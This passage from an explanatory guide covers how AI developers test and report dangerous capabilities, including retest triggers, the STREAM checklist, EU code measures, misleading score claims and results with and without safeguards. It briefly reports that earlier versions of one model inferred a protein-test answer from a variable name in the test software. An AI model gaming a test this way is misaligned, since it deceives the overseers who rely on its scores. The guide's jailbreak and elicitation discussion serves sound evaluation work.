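A margin can run out before its estimated date, so the evaluator should decide in advance which events will prompt a new test. Most of the events below come from examples in the EU code, which requires signatories to revisit their case for a model's safety when they occur. The last column gives a suggested starting point.

| Event | What may have changed | First thing to rerun |
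|---|---|---|
| More training, or access to new tools | The model's ability | Tests of the affected skills |
| Users can afford much larger token budgets | The ability an attacker can reach | The budget sweep |
| Someone publishes a better scaffold or test method | The estimate of hidden ability | The elicitation work |
| A new jailbreak works across a whole domain | The strength of the safeguards | Adaptive attacks on the full system |
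| A serious incident or near miss, even with a similar model | The threat model | The whole assessment |

Signatories that change a model themselves must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. METR's template adds lighter tests during development, including after every doubling of effective compute and before new teams get access. Light tests are useful because they take few enough resources to run often, and a surprising result can lead the developer to run a full test sooner.

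A regular schedule is still necessary because people may not notice a gradual change. Signatories generally have to update the assessment for their most capable models at least every six months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, time horizons grow by a factor of 2.4 in that period. A six-month schedule is frequent enough for a developer whose best model has a 1-hour horizon and whose threshold is 8 hours. If the horizon is already 4 hours, the developer's next model could cross the threshold more than a month before the scheduled test.

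## Reporting a margin so that others can check it

A developer usually measures its own model's margin, decides whether that margin is large enough, and earns money if it releases the model. Outsiders who want to check the decision depend on what the developer publishes. A good report lets them rerun the test or, if that's impossible, work out which condition might overturn the result.

### What to put in the report

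| Item | What to give | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version tested and how it differs from the released one | The released version may be more capable |
| Safeguards | Scores with safeguards on and off, and the number of refusals | A low score may reflect refusals |
| Elicitation effort | Who worked on it, for how long, and what they tried | A lazy search for better performance makes any model look weak |
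| Budget curve | Scores at several token budgets, and whether they were still rising | An attacker may spend more than the evaluator did |
| All runs | The number of runs, the median, the range, and any runs left out | One good or bad run may be luck |
| Scoring rule | What counted as success, in how many tries, and how often the judge was wrong | Each of these can move a score by tens of points |
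| Human baseline | The participants' number, qualifications, time, tools and pay | Unqualified or unmotivated people make a model look strong |
| Threshold | The number, the reason for it, and the date it was fixed | Someone who has seen the score can pick a threshold to suit it |
| Known faults | Broken tools, leaked answers and set-up errors, with the direction of each | Readers can then correct for them |
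| Result that would have changed the decision | For example, "a score above 50% would have delayed the release" | If no result would have changed it, the test did not support it |

The last item is still needed even when every test has a threshold, because developers rarely decide based on one test. If a company sets thresholds on five tests and its model exceeds two of them, readers still don't know whether two is too many.

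*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a good answer from an invented developer. Before testing, the developer tells the UK and US government testing institutes that it will raise the model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions are met. One is that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. The developer may still change its mind after seeing the results, but must say so openly.

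### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues revised it after feedback from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, though much of it would apply equally well to cybersecurity. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it.

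The criteria cover most of the items in the table and a few others. Under STREAM, a report should state how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, whether they disagreed about them, and how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people find ways to get more out of it. For open-weight models, the forecast should cover 12 to 24 months.

STREAM requires all the information to be in one document. If a benchmark's designers published a human baseline but the developer leaves it out of its own report, the developer gets no credit for it. This rule helps readers, who would probably miss something if they had to assemble the evidence from ten papers. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for a poor test as long as readers can see from the report that it is poor.

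*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For eight of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully, and for another eight, at least one met it partly. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

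Reports on individual tests met fewer criteria than those totals suggest, because different reports met different criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

An omitted detail can hide a real improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to pick every correct answer. When SecureBio ran the test that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer format may have been too easy to separate the two models. OpenAI mentioned the format but not how it might affect the comparison. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out.

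The companies could not have followed STREAM, because it also appeared after their reports. All three researchers who graded the reports had helped write STREAM, though they invited each company to dispute its grades. They chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so a typical report from that spring would probably have done worse.

Broader surveys can give more favorable results because they check whether a report covers a topic at all. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models and put xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic at about 80%, with most other developers below 60%. A company can score well on this measure and still omit the details a critic would need. The right passage can also be hard to find. The documents in the study used 97 different labels for information about how to use a model.

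### What the EU code requires

The EU's voluntary code requires more than STREAM in some respects, but most of what it requires goes to a regulator. Under Measure 7.2 of the AI Office's text, a developer must justify in detail why a model's risks are acceptable. This must include the safety margins (which Measure 4.1 requires) and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

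The failure conditions are especially useful because they commit the developer in advance. Suppose the developer writes that its justification fails if a public scaffold doubles the model's time horizon. If someone then publishes such a scaffold, the developer has to update its report and can't easily argue that the scaffold is unimportant.

Under Measure 7.3, which covers the evidence, the developer must describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation for each relevant evaluation. It must compare the scores across model versions and settings, and with human baselines where these apply. It must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with those of the fully elicited model, and state what access and resources its own testers and any outside testers had.

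The developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five samples can show what a test is like but are too few to find most faults. If 10% of runs contain a broken tool, five random samples have only a 41% chance of including one of them. A reader would need 29 samples for a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more, and it probably should whenever a safety claim depends heavily on one test.

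The AI Office receives the full report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if it trusts the developer and has an interim version. Developers can redact the report only on the basis of national security law. They have to give the public only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it can leave out commercially sensitive information. A company could therefore comply without publishing its margins, its failure conditions or any samples.

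### Whether reports support their conclusions

A report can be detailed and still not explain its conclusion. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) criticizes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for this.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, which implied that o3 had not yet reached the company's High threshold. But o3 did so well on one of four biology tests that OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated, and it matched or beat the expert baseline on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these results fell short of the threshold or what results would have crossed it.

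Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently help people through the hardest stages of making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended testing by experts but published results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and roughly the same on the rest. On one test the comparison favours Gemini, because the experts had taken a harder version.

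Stein-Perlman also argues that weak elicitation makes the reported scores too low. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a version of Claude that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable but did not explain why. Google first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, so they don't show how common the problem was.

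None of this shows that the models were dangerous. Answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than helping a novice do it, as the trial with 153 participants suggested, so a company could reasonably argue that a model that scores above expert level can still be safe. But if no score on a test would count as a sign of danger, a low score isn't evidence of safety, and the company should say what other evidence supports its conclusion.

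Companies have a case for looking beyond the scores. The Frontier Model Forum describes capability assessments as a combination of tests, expert judgement and analysis of how an attack might happen. A model may remove one obstacle to making a weapon and leave another in place, so a high score on one test doesn't necessarily show that the model is dangerous. Reed and colleagues suggest several reasons companies might leave information out of their reports. Details of elicitation could help attackers or competitors, published questions could end up in training data, and a judgement based on many kinds of evidence is hard to reduce to a rule in advance. These reasons may justify withholding a prompt or a list of questions, but they don't justify leaving out the experts' scores.

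A few months after the o3 report, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* took the precaution of treating a new product as High in biology, although the company had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. This avoided part of the problem, because OpenAI no longer had to show that the product fell short of High, only that its safeguards worked.

### A system card from 2026

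OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, addresses several of these criticisms. It gives a threshold for each of four biology tests. Three are the score of an expert at roughly the 80th percentile, and the fourth, for the tacit knowledge test, is the experts' consensus score. Because Astra refused many questions, OpenAI also calculated the score with every refusal counted as a success.

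| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether Astra passes the threshold on the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. A report that gave only the 63.3% score would have shown a margin of nearly 17 points that may not exist. The 90% score is an upper limit, since Astra would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

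OpenAI also disclosed faults in its own tests. In a test of protein binding, the model was supposed to work out how many of five candidates were genuine, but some earlier versions of Astra inferred the answer from the name of a variable in the test software. OpenAI is retiring that test. It also keeps a dated log of changes to the card, including a correction to Astra's scores on a health benchmark after it found a configuration error.

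The card is weaker on the dangers that OpenAI says Astra does not pose. On AI self-improvement, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 78% of a set of real research bugs and that this was below its threshold for High. It doesn't give the threshold, so readers can't tell whether the margin was 2 points or 20. OpenAI does publish its four thresholds for the higher Critical level in biology, and Astra fell short of all of them. But OpenAI calls three of them difficult to set, and it doesn't say whether it fixed any of the four before seeing Astra's scores. It describes elicitation only briefly and doesn't say how many hours staff spent on it.

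This pattern makes sense, because a company loses little by publishing a high score once it has accepted the High rating. Disclosure tests a company's openness better when the company claims that a model falls short. Astra's card is also only one company's work. Some of Anthropic's 2026 reporting has drawn similar complaints, such as cheema's objection that Anthropic did not estimate how awareness of being tested had changed its model's behaviour.

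### Results before and after safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should test a model both before and after adding safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows how much harm is possible if someone gets around them, while testing with safeguards shows how hard they are to get around. They reviewed models released up to early 2025 and found that most companies reported only one of the two kinds of test. Anthropic had published results for versions of Claude that rarely refused, and Google had published results only for Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards on.

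To show why both matter, Bowen and colleagues tested four models on chemistry knowledge, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry score | Share of dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70% to 75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70% to 75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

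If a report gives only the chemistry scores, o1 and GPT-4o look equally risky, even though GPT-4o complied far more often. o1 looks about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro if the report gives only compliance rates, but someone who stole o1's weights and removed its safeguards would have a more knowledgeable model than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions mild enough for the models to answer. The compliance rates are for direct requests, and an adaptive attacker would probably get the models to comply more often. A full report would therefore give three results: the model without safeguards, the model with safeguards facing ordinary requests, and the model with safeguards under attack.

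Removing safeguards can also reduce a model's ability, so the version without them doesn't always score higher. On one protein test, Astra scored 0.40 in its ordinary form and 0.35 in a helpful-only version. OpenAI reported both and used the higher score, which is the right choice when claiming that a model falls short.

### How to spot a misleading claim

Misleading claims often contain accurate numbers, and the problem lies in a missing condition.

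A developer may explain its threshold only after it has seen the result. The usual sign is an undated threshold that first appears alongside the score. Comparing reports over time can also help readers spot this. Anthropic wrote of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that one biology benchmark was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. For Claude 4, according to Stein-Perlman, it reported that its models were below the benchmark's threshold and did not mention its earlier judgement. There may have been a good reason for the change, but readers had no way to know.

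Phrases such as "in as little as" and "up to" suggest that someone is presenting the best run as typical, especially if the number of runs is missing. The claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat the Zero Energy range in five hours described the fastest of 12 runs, and the median run took about three times as long. McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting the highest score as well as the average, because a single dangerous answer can matter. Each figure should be labelled so that readers know which one it is.

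An implausibly low score for an older model often means that the test used a known set of prompts chosen to defeat that model. On OpenAI's fixed set of biological jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. On requests that SecureBio chose independently, Astra refused 82.9% and Sol refused 66.2%. SecureBio's test differed in other ways too, so the gaps are not directly comparable, but its results alone would not lead a reader to expect a score as low as 5.8% for Sol. OpenAI explains the older models' low scores beside its table, but people who quote the 97.3% elsewhere can easily leave that explanation out.

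Comparisons across different budgets are harder to spot, because the budget may appear only in a label. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that one developer's reports used "pass@12" for cyber challenges, "pass@1" for many self-improvement tasks and "consensus@32" for biology questions. Pass@12 counts any success in 12 tries, pass@1 allows a single try, and consensus@32 takes the most common of 32 answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time. It would have a 99% chance of getting credit with pass@12, 30% with pass@1 and about 10% with consensus@32. Differences between scores in the three areas would therefore reflect the scoring method more than the model's abilities.

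The last practice is to report that testers found nothing without saying how hard they looked. Bowen and colleagues quote Meta's statement that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious people could do with its largest Llama 3.1 model. That statement would be as true after an afternoon of testing as after a year of testing by experts. OpenAI gives more detail for Astra, for which four outside companies found no qualifying jailbreak. OpenAI describes what those companies could see and how it judged severity, but not how many hours they worked.

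### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a developer announces:

> Larch 3 is nowhere near dangerous at hacking, solving just 14% of tests.

The 14% comes from the public version of this invented model, which refused many of the tasks. It had one attempt at each task and 2 million tokens per attempt. A sound headline based on the developer's fuller results would be:

> With safeguards removed, Larch 3 solves 38% of hacking tests, 12 points below its developer's alarm level.

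The text under it would give the conditions:

> The developer ran a helpful-only version five times on each of 80 unpublished tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. The average success rate was 38% (95% interval 29% to 47%) and was still rising by 6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Three engineers had spent six weeks improving the set-up on separate tasks. A month before the test, the developer told an outside reviewer that its alarm level was 50%. The developer would have delayed the release if the top of the interval had reached that level.

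The new version is less reassuring, but it gives a critic specific figures to argue from. The top of the interval is only 3 points below the alarm level. At 6 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the model would reach 50% with 100 times as many tokens, which would cost a little over $4,000 per run at AISI's estimated price for Claude Opus models. The critic can then argue that the feared attacker could afford that.

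### Hazardous details, leaked tests and short access

Some details should stay private. A full example of a biological weapons question might give readers dangerous knowledge, and a full account of a jailbreak would help people copy it. STREAM lets a developer leave out such details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. For Astra, OpenAI similarly showed selected outsiders its detailed scenarios for biological attacks and published only a summary of its internal report on safeguards.

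Readers depend on the reviewer's statement to judge a confidential review. A useful statement names the reviewer and who paid for the review, lists the documents and transcripts the reviewer saw, and includes anything the reviewer asked for and did not get, along with any disagreements with the developer. Readers learn almost nothing from "An independent expert reviewed our methods."

Leaked test questions are easier to deal with. One redacted example question shows readers what a test is like and does little to help future models cheat. A developer can release more of the harmless questions when it retires a test. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the document that sets a threshold, so that it can later prove it fixed the threshold in advance without having to reveal it at the time. A hash is a short code that anyone with the original document can recompute, and even a small change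 to the document would produce a different code.

Short access is a bigger obstacle. The outside reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss study could recommend only what the company could do in 14 business days. A tester with two weeks may not find what an attacker finds in three months. The report should give the dates of access, the version tested, the budget, and whether the testers had a helpful-only model. Bowen and colleagues want government institutes to have routine access to models without safeguards. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations METR ran with developers in 2026, partly to try out arrangements for outside testing.

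Outside testers also need to be free to publish what they find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates what 12 developers promise in their safety policies. On sharing evaluation results, Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64%, and Google DeepMind 43%. All 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Without that promise, readers can't tell whether outside testers found nothing or found something the developer suppressed.

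A contract could solve much of this by letting the developer remove only specified kinds of hazardous detail and setting a deadline for objections to the rest. Alternatively, the EU code lets a developer have outside evaluators send the details of their access and resources directly to the AI Office. Measure 7.4 requires the developer to include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, and leaves the evaluators in control of publication.

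Testers don't need permission to evaluate open-weight models. The developer of GLM-5.2 described its coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 "under similar token consumption". CAISI tested the model on a software benchmark it had built, with tasks that could not have been in the training data, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Both findings may be accurate, since the developer was describing results on standard benchmarks, but CAISI's would be more informative for a buyer with new software to write.
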